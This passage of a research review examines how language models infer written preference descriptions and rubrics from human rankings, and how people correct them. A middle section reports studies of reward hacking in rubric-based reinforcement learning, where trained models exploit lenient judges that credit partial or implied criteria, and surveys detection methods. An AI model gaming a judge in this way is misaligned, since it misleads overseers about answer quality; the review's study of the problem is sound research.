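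A decision tree would be an attractive executor because a reader can follow how it makes every choice, but it was the least accurate on test. Clifford and colleagues prove one reason for this. Suppose 29 principles each favour A or B. A tree can conclude that A has the majority only after it has found 15 votes for A, because otherwise the unread votes could all favour B. Each endpoint for A therefore leaves at most 14 votes unread and covers at most 2¹⁴ patterns of votes. A has the majority in 2²⁸ patterns, so the tree needs at least 2¹⁴ (16,384) endpoints for A alone. A priority vote needs only 59 endpoints in total. A tree small enough to read has to let a few principles decide. With ICAI+ principles, the learned trees matched the priority vote on 95.5% of test comparisons.

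On Chatbot Arena, the majority vote across all principles became less accurate once the list grew beyond 20 to 30, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

### The same words read by a different model

Even a simple count depends on the model that produces the votes. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles written by each of the six models and had all six annotate them. In 82.8% of cases, two different models agreed on whether an ICAI principle applied. When both marked it as applying, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for ICAI+ principles. (The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% for ICAI principles, but its results section and tables give 72.2%, so the list probably repeats the ICAI+ figure by mistake.) When a model annotated the same principles twice, its votes matched 80.5% of the time, even at a temperature of zero, the setting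 that makes a model's output least random.

These figures allow a rough split between noise and real differences in interpretation. If each model has a fixed interpretation of a principle and departs from it at random on 11% of votes, two runs of the same model would agree about 80.5% of the time. For two different models to agree only 72.2% of the time, their interpretations would have to differ on about 14% of votes. On this simple account, noise causes more of the disagreement than differences in interpretation do, so repeating each vote a few times and taking the most common answer should reduce it.

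The average also combines very different models. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on about 66% of votes. The other five agreed with one another on about 75% for ICAI principles and 77% for ICAI+ principles. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 81% for ICAI+ principles, as high as one model's average agreement with itself. So a description may transfer fairly well between strong models but poorly to a small one.

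Annotators can disagree over some of the wording. One ICAI principle favours the answer with "more specific and professional language". If one answer is specific but casual and the other is formal but vague, the annotator has to decide which adjective matters more. A single principle can therefore leave the same kind of conflict unresolved as a list of principles. The annotator's instructions may make this worse, because they allow it to abstain only if a rule truly can't apply and otherwise require it to pick the better fit when unsure, so it has to vote on many close calls.

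Changing the proposer can change the description while barely changing the score. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each produced a constitution by the same ICAI procedure and then applied their own, with test accuracies of 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's list emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concern. GPT-4o-mini's list favoured inviting the user to say more, practical advice about cash flow and "more detailed cleaning steps". Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores matched, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Few conversations involve cleaning or cash flow, so a list of such principles probably leaves the prompted model to make most choices by itself.

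Findeis and colleagues had earlier reported better transfer. GPT-4o had written the constitution that did best in training on the reversed AlpacaEval labels, and they gave this constitution to two Anthropic models. The table shows accuracy on the held-out pairs.

| Model applying the constitution | No constitution | GPT-4o's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 59% |
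| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 60% |

Both Claude models improved greatly, so the constitution carried information that another developer's models could use. But the test covered at most 65 pairs, and all four repetitions used the same constitution, so they can't show how well another one would work. The task was also coarse, since a model could do well by recognizing that the person wanted the worse answer, even if it interpreted individual principles differently from GPT-4o. The result is therefore compatible with the lower agreement that Clifford and colleagues found when they compared votes on single principles.

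### Descriptions of other people

To test personal constitutions, Findeis and colleagues picked two Chatbot Arena users who appeared to have different preferences. One had made 12 choices and the other 9. GPT-4o wrote a constitution of three principles for each user and then applied both constitutions to both sets of choices, with these average results over six runs:

| Whose choices | Default judge | Own constitution | Other user's constitution |
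|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12 choices) | 83% | 93% | 83% |
| User B (9 choices) | 89% | 94% | 80% |

The default judge was already right on 10 of user A's 12 choices and 8 of user B's 9. On average, the personal constitutions corrected about one choice for user A and half a choice for user B. The researchers held out no data, and they had changed the prompt to ask for rules about the specific topics in each comparison. With three such rules for nine choices, a constitution can fix a mistake by describing the comparison where it occurred. The experiment shows that a constitution can record how these users differed on these choices, but gives little reason to expect it to predict their next choices.

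The differences were larger for the two PRISM groups described at the start of this report. Group A had preferred Mistral-7b over other models, and group B had rejected Llama-2-7b.

| Whose choices | Default judge | Own constitution | Other group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 58% | 77% | 50% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 57% | 61% | 38% |

Again there was no held-out data, and the way the researchers selected the pairs makes the result hard to interpret. Mistral-7b wrote the winning answer in all of group A's pairs, so a constitution could score well by describing how Mistral-7b writes. If people from other regions had also sometimes chosen Mistral-7b, their pairs might have produced the same preference for concise answers. A better test would use the constitution to predict new choices among answers from many models, made by both group members and everyone else. If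 the constitution described the group's taste, it should predict the members' choices more accurately than other people's.

Findeis and colleagues ran one transfer test on held-out data, though it compared two standards of judgement rather than two people. They used GPT-4o-mini to write one constitution from 100 of HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons and another from 100 of its harmlessness comparisons, then to apply both to 1,000 new comparisons of each kind. Each constitution did better than the default judge on its own kind of comparison, but neither transferred well to the other kind. This is the right outcome, because the most harmless reply to a dangerous request is often a refusal, which is also the least helpful reply. The result supports the idea that a constitution can capture what distinguishes one set of choices from another. Testing this for individuals would require enough choices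 from each person to hold some out.

### From general chat to mathematics and code

A description can also be used on subjects that its training comparisons didn't cover. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* with a method called Auto-Rubric, which builds a *rubric*, or set of written criteria, from preference pairs in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model reads one pair and writes criteria that explain the choice. A judge then applies the criteria to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model rewrites the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. This check is less demanding than ICAI's, which tests each principle on all the training comparisons.

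The second stage removes repetition. The algorithm computes an embedding of each criterion, as ICAI does, and picks a set R that maximises the *coding rate*:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

The columns of E are the embeddings, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set at 0.5. The coding rate is larger when the criteria differ more in meaning. For example, if every embedding has length 1, a single criterion gives a rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion instead raises it to 1.10. Adding a duplicate of one of those two unrelated criteria then lowers it to 1.07. The algorithm can therefore detect when new pairs stop adding criteria with new meanings. On HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a language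 model grouped under five headings such as factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements and clear structure.

Xie and colleagues then gave the rubric to judges and tested them on four benchmarks that measure whether a model can identify the better answer. The table gives average accuracy. The hand-written prompt comes from Arena-Hard, an existing chatbot benchmark.

| Judge | No rubric | Hand-written prompt | ICAI | Auto-Rubric |
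|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 82.3% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0% | 82.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.0% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 77.9% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 88.9% |

The rubric came from Qwen3-32B but helped every judge, so it transferred between models. When Xie and colleagues repeated the process five times with different pairs, the scores on each benchmark varied by less than half a point. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best judge, but the rubrics it wrote helped other judges less than Qwen3-32B's did.

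The gains extended beyond the subjects of the original chat data. For Qwen3-32B on one of the benchmarks, accuracy rose by 6.6 points on chat, 2.6 on mathematics and 2.1 on code. It rose by 2.0 points on one group of safety questions and stayed the same on another. Xie and colleagues attribute the transfer to the judge's ability to turn general criteria into ones specific to the task. In a mathematics problem, the judge used the criterion about factual accuracy to penalise rounding too early. In a programming task, it used the criterion about requirements to catch a function that returned the wrong type of value.

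Seventy pairs are far too few for the Occam bound to guarantee anything about a text this long, so the evidence for transfer has to come from the benchmarks. The benchmarks don't show that the judge needed the pairs to learn the criteria. Xie and colleagues take the quick saturation as a sign that a small set of criteria governs human preferences. But the judge may already have valued accuracy, compliance and clarity, and the rubric may mainly have prompted it to check them carefully. Two findings fit this explanation. A rubric from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4 instead of people, did nearly as well, and the hand-written prompt gave most judges some of the same benefit. Repeating the experiment with reversed labels, which Findeis and colleagues used, would help distinguish the two explanations.

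The same caution applies to the claim that 70 pairs can replace the 26 million used to train a competing reward model. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% as a judge with the rubric, compared with 78.2% for a reward model built on Qwen3-8B. But the judge scored 74.4% without the rubric, and each of its verdicts was the majority of ten judgements. Another reward model in the study averaged 90.9% across the four benchmarks, higher than any judge with a rubric.

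Xie and colleagues also used their rubric to train a chatbot. A judge using the rubric labelled the better answer in each pair, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on these labels by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the chosen answers without a separate reward model. The chatbot's win rate against a reference model on Arena-Hard rose from 51.3% to 54.2%, or from 42.8% to 57.0% when corrected for style and length. Training on labels from a leading reward model gave 55.1% before the correction and 50.3% after it, so the rubric seems to have rewarded style less. The labels covered a fixed collection of answers, so the training did not test whether the chatbot would find new answers that mislead the judge.

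### When a model learns to satisfy the description

Reinforcement learning gives it that chance. The model writes answers, a judge checks each one against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers satisfied:

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge marks it as satisfied and 0 if not. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the likely diagnosis, 3 for advice to see a doctor and 2 for a mention of side effects. An answer with only the diagnosis scores 0.5, and so does an answer with only the advice and the side effects.

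Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to this way of combining criteria. They treat all the verdicts together as evidence about one underlying quality, much as examiners estimate ability from a set of test questions. On hard criteria in medicine and science, their method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than a standard training method. They assume that satisfying any criterion indicates the same quality, which may not be true when accuracy and brevity conflict.

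A description can have high held-out accuracy and still be a poor reward, because that accuracy is an average over answers that existing models wrote. Suppose one answer in 100 contains invented details that the judge mistakes for real ones, and the judge gives such answers its highest score. Only about 2% of random pairs include one of these answers, so the mistake lowers held-out accuracy by at most two points. But if the model writes 200 answers and only the one with the highest score is kept, the probability that at least one contains invented details is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, so the winner will usually be a bad answer. Reinforcement learning also makes the judge's rare mistakes common, although it adjusts the model gradually instead of picking from a batch.

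Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the judges' work. The rubrics came from an existing collection, not from rankings, so the study bears on what happens to any written description under training.

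Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

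Some of these rejected credits are noise, since an inconsistent judge would give a few new ones even if the model hadn't changed. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, which is better evidence of exploitation. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained under GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

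The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, such as naming a drug but not its dose. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer had only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Methods such as ICAI+, which make principles more accurate by adding conditions, risk the first kind of error because a judge can overlook the added conditions too.

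A better judge solves only part of the problem, because the rubric itself can leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged without one. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less factually correct, 1.1 less relevant and 2.9 less concise.

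The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it can mislead or ramble. *Rubrics as Rewards (2025)* recommends negative criteria for common or serious errors, which would help with the errors that rubric writers foresee. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and they ran each training set-up only once. The judgements made without a rubric also come from language models, which may penalise long answers more or less than a patient would.

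Training with rubric scores as the reward doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on instruction-following tasks with about seven expert criteria each. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined, while validation answers became a third shorter. Criteria about style and format improved most, and some about facts stayed unresolved. The same judge supplied both the reward and these scores, so we can't tell from them whether the model exploited the judge.

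### What this means for descriptions inferred from rankings

A description inferred from comparisons is likely to have the same kind of gap. If every answer in an archive is polite, even held-out comparisons can't reveal a dislike of rudeness. Training can then produce rude answers for the first time, and the description gives no reason to penalise them. Training can also separate brevity from accuracy where the archive confounds them, because a model that learns to satisfy "select the shorter answer" can write answers that are short and wrong. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) already turns rubrics inferred from preferences into rewards for training models that generate images and other media.

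Researchers have proposed several ways to catch the problem during training:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps, on prompts unlike those in training. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is a warning.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) checks whether a judge still credits a criterion after someone has removed the evidence for it from the answer. This is a version of the flip test, applied to the judge instead of the person.
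- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how they lead a model to exploit it.
- Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so it can indicate when to stop.

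The last measure needs no outside judge, but it treats the rubric as the standard, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. A second judge using the same rubric can't either. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to a single, brittle estimate of the rubric. That suggests keeping several plausible descriptions, as the weighted methods do, and distrusting answers that score well on only one of them. This would help with a confound if at least one description named the true cause, but it wouldn't help with a feature that none of them mentions.

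Finding such a feature requires new judgements on the answers that the trained model now writes. In the politeness example, a person could supply the missing principle with a single choice between a rude answer and a polite one.

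## Studies in which people answer and correct the model

Asking people about the criterion a language model has inferred can reveal mistakes that their archived choices don't. Suppose the model proposes "select the more polite answer" for someone who was choosing by accuracy. If the polite answers in the archive also tend to be the accurate ones, further comparisons from it may never reveal the mistake. The person could reject the principle immediately, or judge a new pair in which the polite answer is wrong. But participants can also change their minds or accept a reason that merely sounds right, so their corrections need testing too.

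### Dimensions that a person can edit

Wojtowicz and colleagues built such corrections into a preference model and tested them with about 900 people. Before anyone makes a choice, their system lists features that might matter in the domain. It samples 100 pairs of options, some very similar and some very different, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, writes five reasons for choosing each option. The model then condenses these 1,000 reasons into a short list of dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For films, the dimensions include humour, action and emotional depth. For moral dilemmas, they include privacy, whose two ends are exposing someone to public attention and protecting personal boundaries.

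The language model scores each option on each dimension using the pairwise judgements described earlier. A separate embedding model represents each option as 4,096 numbers, and a regression finds the direction in that space that best matches the scores. The program can then calculate how much two films differ in humour without running the language model again. In both experiments, the ten dimensions accounted for only about 15% of the variation between options, so the method assumes that most other differences don't affect people's choices.

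After each choice, the program finds the three dimensions on which the chosen and rejected options differed most, relative to each dimension's range. It turns each difference into a provisional statement with one of five strengths, which for films are "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". Someone who picks a comedy over a war film might read that they love humour and aren't into action. In one version of the experiment, participants affirmed or removed each statement. In the other, they could change its strength.

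### How the corrections enter the fit

Each strength corresponds to a number. The real values differ between dimensions, but suppose they are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. In one session, a participant sees four statements about humour. They affirm two that use "like" and one that uses "love", and remove one that uses "aren't into". A removed statement counts as 0, so the average is (1 + 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1. If the participant could choose a strength and changed "aren't into" to "like", the average would be 1.25. Removing a statement therefore records indifference, even if the person holds the opposite preference.

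These averages form a prior, θ̄, for the weights θ in a Bradley–Terry model. Let d_t be the list of differences between the chosen and rejected options in choice t, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The program finds the weights that minimise

−Σ log σ(θ · d_t) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when the weights make the recorded choices likely. The λ term keeps the weights from growing too large, and the μ term pulls them towards the person's corrections. Setting μ to 0 removes the influence of the corrections. The program also rescales θ̄ to the same overall size as the weights it gets from the choices alone, so the corrections determine only the balance between dimensions in θ̄.

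A participant who agrees with every statement adds no information, because the program derived the statements from the choices. The formula still treats this agreement as further evidence, so it counts the same choices twice.

### What the corrections added

The main experiments had 450 participants for moral dilemmas and 449 for films. Each participant made 20 choices, and the program predicted each one from the other 19, so one more correct prediction per person raises accuracy by five percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues randomly assigned people to make choices only, to affirm or remove statements, or to choose the statements' strength. The table gives the change in accuracy.

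| Condition | What the comparison tests | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Ten named dimensions against ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Affirm or remove | Adding corrections to the named dimensions | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choose the strength | Adding corrections to the named dimensions | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The named dimensions helped most, which suggests that a language model's general knowledge of what people care about is useful even before it has any data on the individual. Random directions are easy to beat, however, and Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions did better than these on dilemmas but only about equally well on films, so for films the names made the model easier to interpret but not more accurate.

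Affirming and removing statements improved predictions for dilemmas by slightly less than one choice in 20. For films, predictions got slightly worse, but the drop was within the range of chance. Corrections helped most after the first few choices and helped less as choices accumulated.

The gains also depended on μ and the other settings, which the researchers tuned on some participants and tested on the rest. With the settings used during the experiment itself, corrections added 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 points for films. Only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method in a new domain.

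Participants also compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their corrections and one that didn't. They preferred the corrected summary in both domains and both versions of the task, and the preference was about twice as strong for films. But the film summaries came from the settings where corrections had no reliable effect on accuracy. Participants probably preferred the corrected summary partly because it repeated statements they had just approved. Asking people whether they approve of a summary is therefore a poor substitute for testing it against their choices.

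### Naming the features that mattered

People can also name their own reasons instead of reacting to the model's. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested this with a mushroom-picking game in which the mushrooms vary in six features, such as colour, weight and smell. Their method also uses what people leave out. Suppose someone prefers a green, heavy mushroom to a red, light one and mentions only colour. The program infers that weight didn't matter and adds an artificial comparison in which a green, light mushroom beats a red, heavy one. Colour and weight then no longer vary together in the data, so the program can separate their effects without asking another question.

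The inference is risky if people forget to mention a feature they care about. When two mushrooms differ in all six features and a person names one, the program can swap the values of one or more of the other five between the mushrooms in 31 ways. If the person also cared about weight, 16 of those 31 artificial comparisons swap the weights and may record the wrong winner.

Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people, 12 for each of three types of question. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared their individual features, and the last did both and described what mattered. The last group's answers produced accurate weights from the fewest comparisons, especially when only one feature counted.

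People who compared features found the task harder and took longer than those who only compared mushrooms. The group that also wrote descriptions reported no significant extra difficulty, although it had the most to do. This suggests that groups of 12 were too small to measure effort well. More importantly, Peng and colleagues gave every participant a scoring rule to follow, so the experiment shows that people can communicate a known criterion efficiently but doesn't test whether they can identify their own.

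### Open questions and written instructions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about their own criteria. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. With some participants, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented cases for them to judge. Others wrote a paragraph of instructions or, for articles, labelled existing examples. Everyone had up to five minutes for this and then judged new cases. GPT-4 estimated the probability of each of these answers from what the participant had already said, written or labelled.

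Yes-or-no questions gave better predictions than written instructions on all three subjects, although the difference for moral judgements could have been due to chance. For articles, open questions were clearly better than labelled examples. An open question can uncover a feature that does not vary in any of the comparisons. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less demanding.

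*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* also found that open questions worked much better than comparisons when a language model made the predictions. But the paper's own numerical model, which can use only comparisons, improved predictions more than the language model did with open questions, so the best type of question depends on what the system can do with the answer.

For email addresses, written instructions gave slightly worse predictions than no information. This may have been noise, but some participants also stated rules that they didn't follow. One wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. That person probably hadn't thought of universities. A model that asked about a .edu address would have caught this omission instead of repeating it.

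### Job seekers' descriptions and rankings

When a written description disagrees with a ranking, the ranking may be wrong. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, asked 781 workers on Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, to describe the tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them. The workers then ranked 50 tasks that started in random order. A language model used each description to estimate how much the worker would value each task.

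Most workers moved their favourites to the top and left much of the list alone. Fully sorting a random order of 50 items takes at least 39 moves on average, but the workers' final rankings were only about 19 moves from the starting order. So about 31 tasks kept their original relative order, which accounts for 465 of the 1,225 comparisons in the ranking. A proposer that treated every comparison as a preference would try to explain many that came from the random shuffle. Business students who ranked 31 company projects also left their lists partly unsorted, even though they knew the result would determine their work for a semester.

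The model's rankings agreed with the workers' much better than chance, and agreement was higher for workers who made more moves (moves and disagreement correlated at −0.38). Rusak and colleagues infer that the model was probably more accurate than the average agreement suggests. This is plausible, but careful workers may also have written better descriptions.

The descriptions included conditions that are easy to miss in a ranking. One worker had no microphone or webcam set up, and another avoided tasks about animals after seeing upsetting material. If none of the 50 tasks involves animals, no ranking of them can reveal the second condition.

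Two days later, 704 of the workers came back and chose between up to three tasks, each assigned by a procedure that simulated competition with 49 other workers. One procedure used the workers' rankings, one used a single task they had applied for, and one used the model's estimates. When the competitors wanted different tasks, workers chose the task they had applied for about 45% of the time and the model's task least often. When the competitors wanted the same tasks, workers chose the model's task more often, but they most often chose the task based on their own rankings. The abstract's claim that participants preferred the model's matches over simpler alternatives under heavy competition overstates this result. The procedures also allocated tasks by different rules, so the choices don't measure the quality of the descriptions alone.

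### Fifteen comparisons from each researcher

In the most recent of these studies, *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to predict which research proposals a scientist would prefer. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made only 15 comparisons for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it.

The system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and starts with weights that represent the field as a whole. It learned these weights from the judgments of a panel of language models that had information on how each piece of research later turned out. It then uses the individual's comparisons to adjust the weights and propose conditional rules. It keeps a rule only if the rule improves predictions on held-out comparisons without making any correct prediction wrong.

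Fan and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if it stays the same when the two proposals swap places, and they give more weight to choices the researcher was confident about. With GPT-5.5, the full system scored 0.693. Putting all 15 comparisons in a prompt scored 0.479, and CIPHER, the method that learns from edits, scored 0.524 when adapted to this task.

Most of that advantage came from the general model of the field, which scored 0.680 before it had seen any of the individual's choices. Adjusting the weights brought the score to 0.679, and adding personal rules raised it to 0.693. With 70 test comparisons, the total gain of 0.013 is equivalent to about one comparison. Replacing the general model with one of three existing judges had a much larger effect, lowering the final score to between 0.583 and 0.667.

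With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, personal feedback seemed to help more. The score rose from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.648 with 13, then fell to 0.613 with 15. Such swings are unsurprising with so few tests. Personal feedback is also worth pursuing because two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same proposals, and no general model can predict both correctly. The full system recovered more of these conflicting choices than adjusted weights alone did.

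Fan and colleagues also had 20 researchers from several fields use the system to explore proposals. The system mixed its own recommendations with those of a model that had the person's history in its prompt, and didn't tell the researchers which was which. When the two disagreed and a researcher was more interested in one recommendation, they preferred the system's 68% of the time. This is a useful test on fresh choices, but it didn't include the general model alone, so it can't show how much the personal part contributed.

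### When judging changes the criterion

All these methods treat a person's criterion as something that exists before the questions begin. Shankar (2024) gives a reason to doubt this in *Who Validates the Validators?* The paper presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's output and writes automatic checks for them. People grade some of the outputs, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match their grades. Users needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Shankar calls this *criteria drift* and adds that some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen.

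Suppose someone begins by preferring shorter answers about medicines. On the eleventh comparison, they notice that the short answer leaves out a dangerous interaction, and they start looking for warnings instead. "Select the shorter answer" could describe the first ten choices perfectly and the next ten poorly. If researchers hold out comparisons at random from the whole session, the test mixes the two criteria, and if they hold out the last ten, they measure the change in criterion together with any errors in the description.

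Drift also causes errors in the weighted method described earlier. If each choice follows a criterion 90% of the time, ten choices that favour brevity over warnings multiply the odds for brevity by 9¹⁰. It then takes ten choices that favour warnings over brevity to return the odds to their starting point. A system could give less weight to older choices, but it would then learn more slowly about someone whose criterion hadn't changed.

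Researchers can detect drift in a person's criterion by repeating some early comparisons at the end. A person who follows a fixed criterion 90% of the time, with independent slips, should give the same answer both times in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers don't know the slip rate in advance, so they should also repeat some pairs soon after first showing them. If people give the same answers after two minutes but not after an hour of judging, drift is a better explanation than carelessness.

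In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued more generally that people often construct a preference while answering a question, and that the form of the question influences the result. His best-known evidence, from work with Sarah Lichtenstein, concerns two bets of similar value. One offers a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

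A model would infer from such people's choices that they value safety, and from their prices the opposite. Preferences constructed in this way can still be regular enough for each description to predict new answers to its own kind of question very well, but the description should state how researchers obtained them. Familiar choices are probably more stable. Someone who has bought coffee every day for years doesn't need to construct a preference for it, whereas few people have a settled view on how a chatbot should discuss euthanasia.

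### People's explanations of their own choices

Even when a person's criterion is stable, they may not know what it is. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, instead of observing the cause directly.

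A language model relies on similar theories, learned from people's writing. If a shopper cites the quality of the knit and the proposer also suggests quality, their agreement is weak evidence of why the shopper chose that pair. This weakens the evidence Movva and colleagues drew from the match between their features and annotators' explanations. The stockings are an extreme case, though, because the pairs were identical and shoppers had no good reason to prefer one. A worker who says they avoid tasks that need a microphone because they don't have one is surely right about the cause.

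The simulations by Wojtowicz and colleagues give a rough idea of how much imperfect self-knowledge might reduce accuracy. Their simulated participants knew their own weights and misreported them only one time in ten. For dilemmas, choosing the strength of each statement raised accuracy by 5.7 points for the simulated participants but by only 1.1 points for real ones at the same settings. The gain was also smaller for real people in the other three cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people may systematically overstate or understate some dimensions. The simulation had only 50 participants per condition and simplified their choices in other ways, so errors in self-report may explain only part of the gap.

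### Improvement or persuasion

Changing a criterion can be an improvement. A person might read a description saying that they favour confident answers, realise that confidence has been misleading them, and start checking the facts. The description was correct about their past choices, but a revised one would better guide an assistant acting on their behalf. The person who began to look for warnings about medicines had also learned something. On this view, a loop of answers and corrections should aim more to help people form a criterion they can defend than to reproduce their old choices.

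A statement that persuades a participant can look as accurate as one that describes what they already valued. A fluent sentence such as "You value emotional depth" is flattering and easy to accept. In the film experiment, the program had already selected a strength for each statement, so a participant who wasn't sure could leave it unchanged. They might then choose the more emotional film next time to be consistent with the statement. The statement would predict that choice because it had helped to cause it, and some of the gain in accuracy could arise this way. Wojtowicz and colleagues assigned people to conditions at random and have released the data, so researchers could check for this effect by testing whether choices followed the named dimensions more closely among people who saw statements than among those who didn't.

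Li and colleagues looked for a related effect and didn't find one. People who had talked to GPT-4 answered "yes" to each test question about as often as people who had only written instructions. This is reassuring, but the comparison was between groups, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. And GPT-4 was asking people questions, which probably influences them less than telling them what they value.

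To tell whether a description reveals a person's existing criterion or persuades them to adopt a new one, researchers need to include descriptions they know are wrong for that person. Participants could first make 40 choices with no feedback. The proposer would write a description from 20 of these, without access to the other 20. Researchers would then randomly assign each participant to read their own description, an equally fluent one that predicts their 20 withheld choices badly, or none. Afterwards, all participants would judge new pairs in which the suggested feature conflicts with others, without seeing the description.

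If 80% of people accept their own description and 60% accept a false one, most of the acceptance reflects how plausible the text sounds. The hidden choices are a stricter test because people made them before reading anything. If a person's corrections improve predictions of those choices, the corrections helped identify a criterion the person was already using. If they improve predictions of later choices only, the process has probably changed the criterion. A shift towards the false description, compared with the group that read nothing, would measure how far a suggestion alone can move people.

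The design also needs a later session to distinguish persuasion from a considered change of mind. After a week or two, researchers could tell participants where their description came from, let them revise it and give them new comparisons. Participants who had learned that confidence was misleading them should still be checking the facts, while those who had only gone along with a well-written sentence would probably choose as they did before.
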